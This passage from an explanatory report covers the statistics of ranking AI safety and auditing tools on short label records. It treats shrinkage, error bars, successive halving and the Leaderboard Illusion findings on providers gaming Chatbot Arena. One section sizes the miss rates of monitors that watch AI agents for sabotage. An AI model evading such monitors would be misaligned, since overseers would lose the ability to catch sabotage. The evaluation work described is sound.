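| Medicare's former payment scheme for doctors | 20, 125 or 200 cases | The measure is dropped; a practice with no measures left counts as average |
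| Batting title | 502 plate appearances | Missing appearances count as failures |
| Arena | 1,000 votes | Not listed |

Treating a doctor with too few cases as average is a crude form of shrinkage, because it discards short records and uses long ones without adjustment.

Some software for testing AI systems also sets a minimum. Arawjo's package *evalstats* reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases. In Arawjo's simulations, limiting false alarms without missing real differences became hardest at about 15 cases. Fifteen is therefore a minimum for calculating an error bar, and in the running example it would give a reliability of only 0.29.

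### How well do the minimums work?

Medicare applies the same minimum of 25 cases to readmissions after very different treatments. Thompson, Kaplan and colleagues (2016), in *Reliability of 30-Day Readmission Measures Used in the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, studied hospitals in six states and found that about a quarter of the payments for excess readmissions depended on unreliable rates.

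Healthcare Economist's *Are quality bonus payments based on hospital readmissions reliable* (2016), a blog post about the study, compares the reliability of readmission rates for each treatment with a benchmark of 0.70. Heart failure had the most patients, but its reliability was 0.61 and only 16.6% of hospitals passed the benchmark. Heart bypass surgery had few patients, but its reliability was 0.78 and 86.6% of hospitals passed. Bypass surgery had higher reliability because its readmission rates varied more between hospitals, from 11.4% to 47.1%, compared with 16.1% to 36.2% for heart failure.

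Some evidence supports a minimum of 25. Critics had argued that Medicare's statistical method distorts the ratings of small hospitals because it shrinks their results towards the average for all hospitals. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) compared Medicare's method with one that shrinks results towards a more suitable average. The two methods agreed fairly well on star ratings except for the smallest hospitals, and the researchers concluded that Medicare's method causes no distortion above 25 cases. But because both methods use the same patients, they can agree on a rating that is mostly luck.

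*The impact of surgical volume on hospital ranking* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) more directly tests Medicare's minimum for ranking hospitals on infections after colon surgery. Medicare cuts payments by 1% for the quarter of hospitals that do worst on a set of safety measures, and it leaves hospitals with less than one predicted infection out of the infection ranking. The researchers used data on 39,468 patients at 149 hospitals, and about 3% of the patients had a serious infection. They estimated how much the hospitals really differed, simulated 10,000 sets of results with known true infection rates, and checked how often the ranking was right.

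Of the 134 hospitals above the minimum, only four had at least an 80% chance of being ranked in the worst quarter if they belonged there. Fifty had more than a 10% chance of being ranked there if they didn't. The number of operations a hospital needed depended on which of these mistakes mattered more.

| Goal | Predicted infections needed | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|
| At least an 80% chance of catching a hospital that is truly in the worst quarter | 25.5 | 848 |
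| At least an 80% chance that a hospital ranked in the worst quarter belongs there | 11.3 | 377 |
| At most a 10% chance of wrongly ranking a hospital in the worst quarter | 6.0 | 200 |
| At least a 90% chance that a hospital ranked outside the worst quarter belongs outside it | 5.0 | 161 |

These numbers apply to one company's hospitals, and Ye and colleagues stress that the right minimum varies with the infection rate and the differences between hospitals. People who run a leaderboard of safety tools could repeat the simulation with their own estimates of a and b.

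One predicted infection is very little information. An average hospital at that minimum has a 37% chance of no infections, which gives it a perfect result, and a 26% chance of two or more, which makes it look at least twice as bad as it is. Yet *Stability of hospital quality indicators over time*, a study of German hospitals, excluded between 11% and 40% of hospitals, depending on the treatment, with a similar rule that required enough patients for about one expected event per year.

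### What a minimum does badly

A minimum number of labels excludes the most extreme lucky scores, such as 3 out of 3, but a tool that barely qualifies is still ranked in the same way as one with ten times as many labels. Suppose a leaderboard requires 30 labels, and ten of its tools have 30 while ten others have 300. If both groups are equally good on average, a tool with 30 labels will still come first about 73% of the time, because scores based on fewer labels vary more by chance.

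Ranking tools once they reach a minimum number of labels also gives makers a reason to stop collecting labels while they are ahead. Suppose a tool with a true hit rate of 0.60 qualifies at 25 labels, and its maker can stop at any point up to 100. If the maker stopped at the highest score in that range, the tool's reported hit rate would average about 0.66. Baseball players can do the same. In 2011, José Reyes left the last game of the season after getting a hit in his first at bat, and he won the National League batting title by .337 to .332.

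Arena doesn't let anyone pause or end a test of a public model once it has begun, so a maker can't stop when the score looks good. With shrinkage, it matters less when a test stops. If the prior is right and the record includes every label, a tool's expected true hit rate is the same whether its maker planned that number of labels or stopped because the score looked good.

A high minimum affects new tools most. If labels come from users, and users find tools through the leaderboard, an unlisted tool may never collect enough labels to appear. Updates make this worse, because old labels may not describe the new version. A tool with a new version every three months would need almost seven labels a week to reach 86 before the count restarts. Arena may show new models to voters more often, which shortens the wait, but an auditing tool with a handful of users can't collect labels that way.

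### Error bars for short records

A leaderboard can show how uncertain each score is instead of hiding tools with few labels. The usual 95% error bar, with a standard error calculated from the score itself, works for large samples because averages of many independent results are approximately normal (the central limit theorem).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well error bars based on the central limit theorem work for small evals. They drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, simulated test results for 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and counted how often the error bar contained the true accuracy. Even with 100 questions, the 95% error bars contained it only 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions.

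The error bar fails most clearly when a tool gets everything right or everything wrong. The estimated standard error is then zero, so the bar has no width and a score of 3 out of 3 appears exact. In a simulation like Bowyer and colleagues', half of all three-question tests end in one of these two ways, so the bars would contain the true accuracy only about half the time. For scores close to 0 or 1, the bar can also extend past the end of the scale.

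Bootstrap intervals have the same problem with perfect records, since resampling 3 right answers always gives 3 right answers. Bowyer and colleagues found that these intervals missed the true accuracy too often, and Arawjo advises against them for fewer than 100 cases. Arawjo also simulated right-or-wrong results for two systems tested on the same cases, and no bootstrap interval for the difference between the systems was reliable, even with 100 cases.

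Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for a single score. It contains every true hit rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed score, with the standard error calculated from that possible hit rate instead of from the score. Its lower end, for an observed score s on n labels and z = 1.96, is

lower bound = [s + z²/(2n) − z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect record of n labels, the lower bound simplifies to n/(n + 3.84), so the bound for 3 out of 3 is 0.44. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval that initially treats every hit rate as equally likely, which amounts to adding one right and one wrong label to the record. The older "exact" Clopper-Pearson interval is safe but wider than necessary.

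### Ranking by the lower bound

Some rankings sort by the lower bound instead of the score, so a short record has to be very good to rank high. The table compares this method with shrinkage, using the three records from the shrinkage discussion and a fourth, mediocre one.

| Record | Observed score | Wilson lower bound | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 of 200 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 21 of 25 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
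| 110 of 200 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.63 |

Both methods rank the tool with 150 right answers first, but they rank the new tool with 3 out of 3 differently. The Wilson bound puts it below a tool that has proved worse than average. Shrinkage puts it above that tool, because a new tool is probably about average and three right answers are slight evidence that it is better.

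If the prior in the running example is right, the newcomer has an 81% chance of being the better of the two. It is only slightly riskier, with about a 5% chance that its true hit rate is below 0.50, compared with 4% for the tool with 110 out of 200. The Wilson order makes sense for someone who doesn't trust the prior, for example because anyone can submit a tool and many submissions may be worthless.

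A lower bound suits decisions that require evidence that a tool works, such as approving it to replace human checks. A laboratory deciding which tool to try next should use shrinkage, because the Wilson lower bound gives a tool with no labels a score of zero and would keep it at the bottom of the ranking.

Shrinkage is sometimes stricter with new tools than the Wilson bound, however. Under the Wilson bound, a new tool with a perfect record needs only 9 labels to outrank the tool with 150 out of 200, compared with 17 under shrinkage. The Wilson formula doesn't account for how rare excellent tools are. An average tool has a 1% chance of getting 9 in a row right, so on a leaderboard with hundreds of new tools, a few would probably reach the top by luck.

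The bound, like the usual error bar, is unreliable for a tool chosen because of its high score. In the running example, about 22% of the tools that got 21 out of 25 right have a true hit rate below the bound of 0.65, instead of the intended 2.5%.

### Clean records and rare failures

Some safety tools have to be right almost every time. A monitor that watches an AI agent for sabotage may be useful only if it misses very few attempts, and on a small test it may miss none. If a tool has a miss rate of q, its chance of a clean record on n independent cases is (1 − q)^n. The highest miss rate that would still give a clean record 5% of the time is

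upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A tool that has missed nothing in 20 cases could still have a long-run miss rate as high as 13.9%, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit. For larger samples of n cases without a miss, the limit is roughly 3/n. At the same confidence level, ruling out a miss rate of 5% takes 59 cases without a miss, and ruling out 1% takes 299.

Only cases in which the tool could have failed count towards n. An evaluator that caught all 48 harmful outputs in the study by Wan and colleagues could still miss about 6% of harmful outputs in general, and the 992 harmless outputs would give no information about its miss rate.

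Tools with no recorded misses are also hard to rank. On 20 cases, a tool that misses 1% of attempts has an 82% chance of a perfect record, and a tool that misses 5% has a 36% chance, so the two will tie with perfect records about 29% of the time. Testing them on harder cases would produce more misses and separate them sooner, but the ranking would then reflect performance on hard cases, which may differ from performance in ordinary use.

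## How can a promising tool be promoted without rewarding a lucky start?

People usually try a tool on a few cases, use it more if it does well, and eventually rely on it. This saves labels, but luck in the first few cases can decide which tools ever get a proper test. Evaluators can reduce the role of luck by deciding in advance how many labels each tool gets before they drop it, and by using new cases to score the tools they keep.

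### How early luck lasts

Users favor tools near the top of a leaderboard, and their cases become new labels, so a tool near the bottom gets few new labels. Suppose a new tool has a true hit rate of 0.70 and an established one has 0.60. The new tool has a 15% chance of getting at most 5 of its first 10 cases right. If everyone then goes back to the established tool, the new tool's score stays at 0.50 or lower, and nobody finds out that it is better.

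The mistake of overrating a poor tool tends to correct itself. If a poor tool gets 9 of its first 10 cases right, people use it more, and the extra labels bring its score down.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that because of this asymmetry, average scores are too low when options with better results get more samples. In its smallest example, two options get one sample each, and a third goes to whichever did better, or to the first if they tie. If both are tools with a true hit rate of 0.60, the first tool's score averages 0.528 and the second's 0.552. When the first tool starts with a right answer, it always gets another sample, which lowers its expected score from 1 to 0.80. When it starts with a wrong answer, it gets another sample only if the other tool was also wrong, so its score often stays at 0.

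Nie and colleagues also simulated three options over 500 rounds. A greedy rule, which always samples the current leader, can get stuck on a worse option, and it left the best option's average too low. A rule that also favoured options with few samples soon removed the bias in the best option's average. A simpler remedy is to assign some labels at random, but randomly assigning a tenth of 1,000 labels would give each of twenty tools only five on average.

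### Dropping tools in rounds

Statisticians call the choice of what to sample next a bandit problem, and they call each option an arm. Many bandit rules are designed to get good results while the sampling is still under way. Such rules suit a company that compares tools during real audits, because every case it gives to a poor tool may mean a missed fault. In tests on planted behaviours, a wrong answer does no harm, and only the final choice of tool matters. Finding the best option in that setting is called best-arm identification.

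Promoting promising tools conflicts with guarding against lucky starts, because a rule that avoids testing tools that look poor yields little evidence about them. *Pure Exploration for Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the tighter the limit on a rule's losses during testing, the further its final choice may fall short of the best option. When there are many samples, dividing them equally among the tools is a good baseline.

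Successive halving is a method for best-arm identification with a fixed budget. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015), in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*, describe it roughly as follows:

1. Divide the budget equally between the rounds. The number of rounds is the base-2 logarithm of the number of options, rounded up.
2. In each round, divide the samples equally between the remaining options.
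3. Drop the worse half, and repeat until one option remains.

The table applies this to twenty tools and 1,000 labels, keeping the larger half when the number of tools is odd.

| Round | Tools left | New labels per tool | Total labels per tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 | 5 | 40 | 70 |
| 4 | 3 | 66 | 136 |
| 5 | 2 | 100 | 236 |

The last two tools get more than twenty times as many labels as those dropped first, but the first cut relies on only 10 labels per tool. In the running example, that cut would remove the truly best tool about 17% of the time, according to a rough calculation with normal curves.

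Jamieson and Talwalkar used the method to choose settings for training machine-learning models. It typically reached similar accuracy about ten times faster than standard methods. Their measurements stabilized as training continued, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method works with noisy labels.

A related method, Successive Rejects, drops one option at a time, as *Asymptotically Optimal Linear Best Feasible Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2025) explains. It would need 19 rounds for twenty tools, which is impractical if every round means waiting for human labellers. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) gives a measure of how hard it is to find the best option:

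difficulty = sum of 1/gap² over all the other options

The gap here is how far a tool's true average falls below the best tool's. A tool 2 percentage points behind the best adds 25 times as much difficulty as one 10 points behind. Most of the labels therefore go to telling close rivals apart, although choosing the wrong one does little harm.

Other methods set a required confidence instead of a budget and keep collecting labels until they reach it. This could take a very long time when the tools perform similarly. In the running example, even 400 labels per tool left about four plausible winners.

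### Two rounds with 1,000 labels

Two rounds of labeling are often enough. With 1,000 labels, an evaluator could give each of the twenty tools 50 labels in one round, or give each tool 25 labels and then give the best five 100 more each. The table compares the two plans, using normal approximations for the last three columns.

| Plan | Labels behind the final choice | Reliability | True hit rate of the chosen tool | Its score | Overstatement |
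|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 labels for every tool | 50 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| 25 for every tool, then 100 more for the best five | 125 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.04 |

The reliability figures are for the whole group of tools. The five finalists are more alike, so the reliability of the ranking among them is below 0.77.

The second plan improves the chosen tool's expected true hit rate by only about 1 point, but it halves the overstatement. Giving each of the twenty tools 125 labels would take 2,500 labels and hardly improve the choice further.

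The main risk is that the first cut drops the truly best tool, which misses the top five about a quarter of the time. Even a tool with a true hit rate of 0.75 has a 15% chance of getting 16 or fewer of its 25 cases right, usually too few to make the top five. Keeping ten tools instead of five would reduce the best tool's risk of being cut to about 8%, but each finalist would get only 50 more labels.

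### Scoring the winner on fresh labels

Fresh labels, which played no part in choosing a tool, give it a score with no winner's curse.

Suppose a company promotes a tool that got 21 of 25 cases (84%) right. Its expected true hit rate is about 70%, so it should get about 70 of 100 new cases right. Any score from about 55 to 84 would be unsurprising, and there is about a 97% chance that it will score below 84. A fall from 84% to 70% is therefore no evidence that the tool has become worse. A score of 50 would be a good reason to look for a cause, such as harder cases or a faulty update.

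An evaluator can hold back some labels to score the winner after choosing it. With 1,000 labels, each tool could get 25, the best five could get 80 more, and the winner could get the last 100. Compared with using every label to choose the winner, this lowers the winner's expected true hit rate by less than half a percentage point, and it gives an unbiased score with a standard error of about 4.5 points. If the evaluator instead uses the last labels to choose among several finalists, it needs another fresh set to score the one it promotes.

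When labels are too scarce to keep any back, the same ones can take turns at choosing and scoring. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, do this with a method called SIREN, published in May 2026. It is meant for developers who try many prompts or configurations of a language model and keep the best. It has five steps:

1. Freeze the shortlist of candidates when the search ends.
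2. Take test items that played no part in the search and split them at random into two halves.
3. Give each candidate a weight based on its score on the first half, with higher weights for higher scores.
4. Score the candidates on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat this with other splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

A bootstrap then gives the average a confidence interval that allows for luck in both the choosing and the scoring.

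In one simulation, Zhang and colleagues compared two equally good systems, one with 50 candidates and the other with 3. When they compared each system's best score on the same 500 items, the system with 50 candidates came out ahead 94% of the time. SIREN's intervals overlapped in every run, so it never produced a winner. This test favours SIREN, however, because SIREN required intervals that did not overlap, while the best-score comparison accepted any lead.

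The main tests used eleven language models on mathematics and law questions. On average, the best candidate's score was 1.0 to 3.1 points above a reference value, depending on the subject and the search method, while SIREN's estimate was within 0.2 points of it. But the reference was a weighted average over the shortlist, which is the value SIREN is designed to estimate. With the weighting used in these tests, five candidates with scores from 0.60 to 0.80 would each get between 18% and 22% of the weight, so the best candidate should score above the average even without luck.

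When Zhang and colleagues instead compared each method with its own target on fresh data, the best score and SIREN were about equally accurate, with average errors of 0.22 and 0.24 points. The tests therefore don't show that SIREN predicts a chosen candidate's performance better than the candidate's raw score does.

A company that will use only one safety tool would need weights that favour the leader much more strongly. Such weights make the interval less reliable when the tools perform similarly. In another simulation with two candidates, choosing a single winner in each split gave 95% intervals that contained the true value as little as 89.8% of the time. Weights that favoured the leader moderately kept this figure between 93.7% and 96.0%.

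### Raising the bar to allow for luck

Employers have the same problem when they promote people. *The Peter Principle* (Lazear, 2004) gives a statistical explanation for the old joke that people rise to their level of incompetence. If a firm promotes everyone who gets three heads in three coin tosses, then asks them to toss three more times, seven out of eight will do worse. In real jobs, performance depends partly on ability and partly on luck, so people promoted for performing well do worse on average afterwards, even if the firm promoted the right people.

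Lazear shows that a firm can allow for luck by raising the bar for promotion. In his example, a difficult job suits people whose ability is above 2, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1. If luck varies as much as ability, the firm should promote only people whose observed performance is above 4.01. This is close to what the formula for regression to the mean gives, because ability accounts for half the variance in observed performance (a reliability of 0.5), so someone with an observed performance of 4 has an expected ability of 2. When the standard deviation of luck is only 0.1, Lazear puts the bar at 2.08, while the formula gives 2.02.

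The same calculation works for auditing tools. If a company wants an expected true hit rate of at least 0.70, a tool in the running example needs 22 right answers out of 25 (0.88), or 74 out of 100. When the required rate is below the group average, a tool can qualify with a score lower than that rate. For a required rate of 0.55, 12 out of 25 (0.48) is enough, because a score that low is probably partly due to bad luck.

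Scores still fall after promotion when the bar is raised, but the promoted tools remain good enough on average. Lazear also points out that the people a firm turns down are undervalued on average, so their performance should improve later. So if promoted tools do worse on new cases and rejected tools do better on those cases, luck is a likely explanation. If both groups do worse, the new cases may be harder.

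The firm can also wait for more evidence, but then good people spend longer in the wrong job. Lazear compares promoting after one period with waiting two periods for perfect information. When luck varies as much as ability, waiting gives slightly more output over three periods, 3.004 against 3.000. The gain is small because only about 2% of the people in the example suit the difficult job. Without luck, promoting early is better. Similarly, a company should test a new tool for longer when the labels are noisy, unless its current tool is so poor that delay does a lot of harm.

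### Biases from choosing along the way

When early results decide which tools get more labels, scores can be too low or too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, separate three causes. Giving more samples to options that are doing well makes their averages too low. Stopping when results look good or picking the option with the best results makes the averages too high.

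For an option picked in advance, they give the size of the bias as

bias = −(covariance of its average and its number of samples) / (expected number of samples)

If a tool gets more labels after good results, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. If testing stops when the results look good, high averages tend to come from short records, and the bias is positive. In the extreme case where an evaluator stops at a tool's first right answer, a tool with a true hit rate of 0.60 would score about 0.77 on average.

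The two-round plan can bias scores in both directions. A tool with a true hit rate of 0.60 gets a final score of about 0.58 on average, because an unlucky first round usually ends its testing and leaves the low score in place, while a lucky first round is averaged with 100 more labels. Averaging the final scores would therefore underestimate the whole field's hit rate, even though the winner's score is still about 4 points too high.

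With the right prior and complete records, shrinkage needs no extra correction for any of this. Otherwise, fresh labels are the simplest solution.

### Adding labels until the answer is clear

An evaluator can keep adding labels until the scores are precise enough, instead of fixing the number in advance. *Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, October 2025) recommends this for language models. The evaluator calculates a Bayesian interval for each model's success rate, adds samples until the interval narrows to a width chosen beforehand, and declares no winner while intervals overlap. The calculation starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. For right-or-wrong answers, this ranks models in the same order as plain averages, so the benefit is the intervals, not a better ranking.

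They simulated models answering 30 questions repeatedly to estimate how many samples ranking models correctly might take. Two of the models had true success rates of 0.608 and 0.621. After 80 attempts at every question, the chance of ranking these two correctly was 83.7%. Reaching about 95% took 199 attempts per question, or almost 6,000 answers per model.

Hariri and colleagues also ranked eleven real models on mathematics competitions, with 80 attempts at each problem. The order settled after an average of 27 attempts on one competition and 44 on another, but on a third it hadn't settled by the end. "Settled" means that the order matched the one after all 80 attempts, which may itself be wrong. As with repeated runs on AuditBench, extra attempts also can't remove the luck of which problems a competition contains. Because the number of attempts was fixed at 80, these experiments didn't test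 the rule of stopping when intervals become narrow enough.

For a safety tool with a hit rate near 0.60, a margin of error of 10 points requires about 92 labels, and a margin of 5 points requires about 370. Stopping when the margin reaches a chosen size causes little bias, because the margin depends mostly on the number of labels. Stopping as soon as one tool is clearly ahead is riskier. If an evaluator compares two equally good tools after every 25 labels, up to 125, the chance of finding at least one significant difference is about 14% instead of 5%. With twenty such comparisons, it is about 25%.

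An evaluator who wants to check the results at any time can use a confidence sequence instead of an ordinary interval, according to *Confidence Horizons* (2026). *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) defines a confidence sequence as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a chosen probability that all of them contain the true value.

One simple confidence sequence for a tool's hit rate works like the imaginary gamblers described earlier. For each possible hit rate, the probability of the tool's record is averaged over all hit rates from 0 to 1, then divided by the record's probability at that particular hit rate. This ratio corresponds to a gambler's money, and the 95% interval contains every hit rate whose ratio is below 20.

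This protection makes the intervals wider. For 60 right answers out of 100, the confidence sequence runs from about 0.44 to 0.75, while an ordinary interval runs from 0.50 to 0.70. *Time-uniform central limit theory, asymptotic confidence sequences, and anytime-valid causal inference* (2021) offers versions with weaker assumptions, but their guarantee holds only for large samples, so they are risky for a tool with 25 labels.

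A confidence sequence for one tool also doesn't correct for choosing the best of twenty. To have 95% confidence in all twenty sequences at once, an evaluator could raise the cutoff from 20 to 400, which widens the intervals further.

An evaluator who needs to check the results only a few times can schedule the checks in advance and use a smaller correction. With two equally spaced checks on a pair of tools, requiring a difference of 2.18 standard errors at each check, instead of 1.96, keeps the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%.

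### What each mistake costs

A 5% risk of error is a convention, and it may not suit the decision. A company can set its own bar by comparing the cost of promoting a poor tool with the cost of missing a good one. It should promote a tool when

chance that the tool is good > cost of a poor promotion / (cost of a poor promotion + cost of a missed good tool)

Suppose a tool counts as good if its true hit rate is above 0.70. If promoting a poor tool is three times as bad as missing a good one, the company should promote a tool only when the chance that it is good is at least 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. The table shows how many right answers a tool needs to reach that threshold in the running example.

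| Cost of a poor promotion, compared with a missed good tool | Required chance that the tool is good | Right answers needed out of 25 | Right answers needed out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as high | 75% | 24 | 78 |
| Equal | 50% | 22 | 74 |
| A third as high | 25% | 19 | 70 |

The costs change the bar for promotion a lot with 25 labels and less with 100, because fewer labels leave more doubt.

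The calculation treats every poor tool as equally bad, but a tool with a true hit rate of 0.69 does much less damage than one at 0.50. If the loss from a poor tool is proportional to how far its hit rate falls below 0.70, and the gain from a good tool grows equally fast above 0.70, the company can require an expected true hit rate of at least 0.70. That again means 22 hits out of 25 or 74 out of 100.

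The harm from keeping a poor tool or dropping a good one usually changes with the stage. In the first round, keeping a poor tool wastes only some labels, while dropping a good one may be permanent, so the bar for promotion should be low. When a tool is about to replace human checks, promoting a poor one could let dangerous behaviour through, so the bar should be much higher. A company can add a stage in between by running the new tool alongside its existing checks. A poor tool then does little harm, and every case that both examine can provide a fresh label.

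## How can tool makers game a ranking that feeds on feedback?

A high rank brings a tool users, money and trust, so its maker has a reason to raise the score even without improving the tool. Short records make this easier, because a few lucky or false labels can move a tool far up the list.

### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical patterns tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

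The regressional form of Goodhart's law is selection on noise. It produces the winner's curse among the twenty auditing tools, even though none of their makers tried to cheat. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect occurs with every imperfect measure.

In the extremal form, a relationship that holds for ordinary scores breaks down for extreme ones. Suppose a company automatically generates thousands of attack prompts and keeps those that a judge rates most successful. The judge may be accurate on normal text, but those prompts may produce strange text that nobody has tested the judge on.

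The causal form occurs when someone acts on a trait that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If good auditing tools tend to write long reports because they investigate more, a buyer might require long reports from every tool, and the reports would get longer without revealing more faults.

In the adversarial form, other people pursue their own goals. A maker who learns which hidden behaviours a test covers can build a tool that looks for those and little else.

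Shrinkage corrects for having few cases, so it helps only with the regressional form of Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of AI agents, says this form seems the easiest to beat. In the other three forms, a tool's score can be misleading even with 10,000 labels, and shrinkage would hardly change it.

### Entering one tool 27 times

Suppose a maker has a tool with a true hit rate of 0.60 and enters 27 copies of it, each scored on 25 labels. The best copy should score about two standard errors above its true rate, which is 0.60 + 2.0 × 0.098, or 0.80 (an exact calculation gives 0.79). A rival tool with a true hit rate of 0.75, entered once, scores 0.75 on average. If the maker publishes only the best copy, that copy outscores the better tool about 56% of the time and ties with it about 16% of the time.

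Shrinkage doesn't correct the order, because both published records have 25 labels. It lowers a score of 0.80 to about 0.68 and a score of 0.75 to about 0.66. The problem is that 26 records are missing. Someone who saw all 675 labels and knew they belonged to one tool would estimate its hit rate at about 0.60, with a standard error of less than 2 points.

Longer records make the trick much less effective. With 100 labels per copy, the best copy would score only about 0.70, and the better tool would usually win.

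### Why first place rewards erratic tools

A maker can also improve the odds of coming first by building a tool whose results vary more. In a field of twenty tools like those in the running example, the top tool typically gets about 21 answers right out of 25. A steady tool with a true hit rate of 0.65 gets that many about 3% of the time.

Suppose a worse tool, with a true hit rate of 0.60, succeeds or fails on whole families of hidden behaviours at once. If its 25 labels are equivalent to only about six independent ones, its score has a standard error of about 0.20, and it has about a 13% chance of getting at least 21 right, by a normal approximation. It also comes last more often, but its maker loses nothing by ranking twentieth instead of tenth if only first place brings customers.

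*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a more extreme case, in which the error in a measure has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's. The measure and the goal are then negatively correlated among the top scores. With normally distributed errors, the paper finds only a very weak form of Goodhart's law. A hit rate can't exceed 1, so it has no power-law tail.

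### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, using data on 2 million votes, 243 models and 42 providers. It found that some providers tested several versions of a model under code names, saw the scores privately and published only the version they preferred. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

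To find the hidden entries, the researchers collected about 5,800 comparisons from January to March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and 10 to Google. They also found 16 from Meta on the leaderboard for image understanding, for a total of 43. They found no private variants from academic laboratories. These counts are approximate, because a model can be wrong about who made it.

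The published entry can also differ from the model that people can download. Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised to please human voters. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

Singh and colleagues simulated private testing with variants whose ratings were scattered around 1200. Choosing the best of 20 raised the reported rating by about 50 points. A model with a 50-point lead wins about 57% of votes. Elsewhere the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from only 10 variants, which conflicts with this result.

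They also tried it on the real leaderboard. They submitted two identical copies of a model, the one mentioned earlier with two different ratings, and four other models ranked between the copies. Two different versions of a larger model received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is about 1.1 standard errors, so it is ordinary luck. But a provider that can submit two copies and hide the lower score gains about 6 points on average from that luck.

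Providers can also use private variants to collect the questions that users ask. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. A model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while one from the startup Reka appeared in at most 3.3%.

To test whether this data helps, the researchers trained three versions of a small language model, with 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Chatbot Arena. On ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the three versions had win rates of 23.5%, 42.7% and 49.9%, in that order, against a model from Meta. On MMLU, the multi-subject exam, they scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%. The Arena data helped with questions like Arena's without making the model better in general.

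The paper's other simulations concern models that leave the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that 205 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operators had officially listed only 47 as retired. In a simulation with four models, retiring one when the mix of questions changed halfway through altered the final order. A ranking of auditing tools could have the same problem if retired tools kept scores from hidden behaviours that newer tools never faced.

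### The operators' reply and the new rules

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, the leaderboard's operators, then called LMArena, disputed much of this. They wrote that any provider could test several variants and that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They objected that ArenaHard shows little about the real leaderboard because it uses a model judge instead of human votes. They also said that showing the best models more often gives users a better experience.

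LMArena pointed out that the simulated gain from private testing depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the ratings. Its own estimate was a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

Luck alone could plausibly account for a figure of 11 points. A rating based on 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 identical copies would be rated about 14 points too high. With 27 copies and only 1,000 votes each, the overstatement would be about 22 points. The simulation's 50 points also include real differences between variants, which new votes won't remove. LMArena thinks it is good that the leaderboard helps providers find their best model, but a provider with 27 tries has an advantage over one with a single try, and the version that wins the most votes may not be the best for other purposes.

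Willison complained that the operators' first replies didn't address the point he found most interesting, that providers could test dozens of models and publish only the best score.

The rules have changed since then, but not on this point. LMArena's mid-2025 *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records a "preliminary" tag from September 2025 for models that providers had tested anonymously before release, which stays until enough new votes come in. Under Arena's newer rules, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a provider that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

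| What Singh and colleagues recommended | Arena's newer rules |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every variant tested | Arena gives private results only to the provider |
| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty fastest | Usually equal chances for public models, with adjustments |
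| List every retired model | Public list |

The tag shows readers that a score may be lucky, but new votes remove the luck completely only if Arena drops the old ones. If Arena keeps 1,000 old votes and adds 1,000 new ones, a 22-point overstatement would shrink to about 11 points.

### False votes and new names

Someone who recognises a tool's output can vote for it regardless of its quality. Singh and colleagues cite studies that found Chatbot Arena easy to manipulate this way, but didn't test it themselves. Since September 2025, Arena has removed votes from users with statistically unusual voting patterns. It also filters out votes where an answer revealed which model wrote it.

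Safety tools with short records would be easier to push up the ranking with false votes. Ten false votes would raise a tool with 15 right answers out of 25 from 0.60 to 0.71, but would have almost no effect on a tool with a record of 10,000 answers. Labels from planted behaviours avoid this problem because they don't depend on votes.

A maker can also get rid of a bad record by starting again under a new name. Shrinkage makes this tempting because a tool with no labels gets the group average of 0.60, while a tool with 10 right answers out of 25 gets a shrunk score of 0.52.

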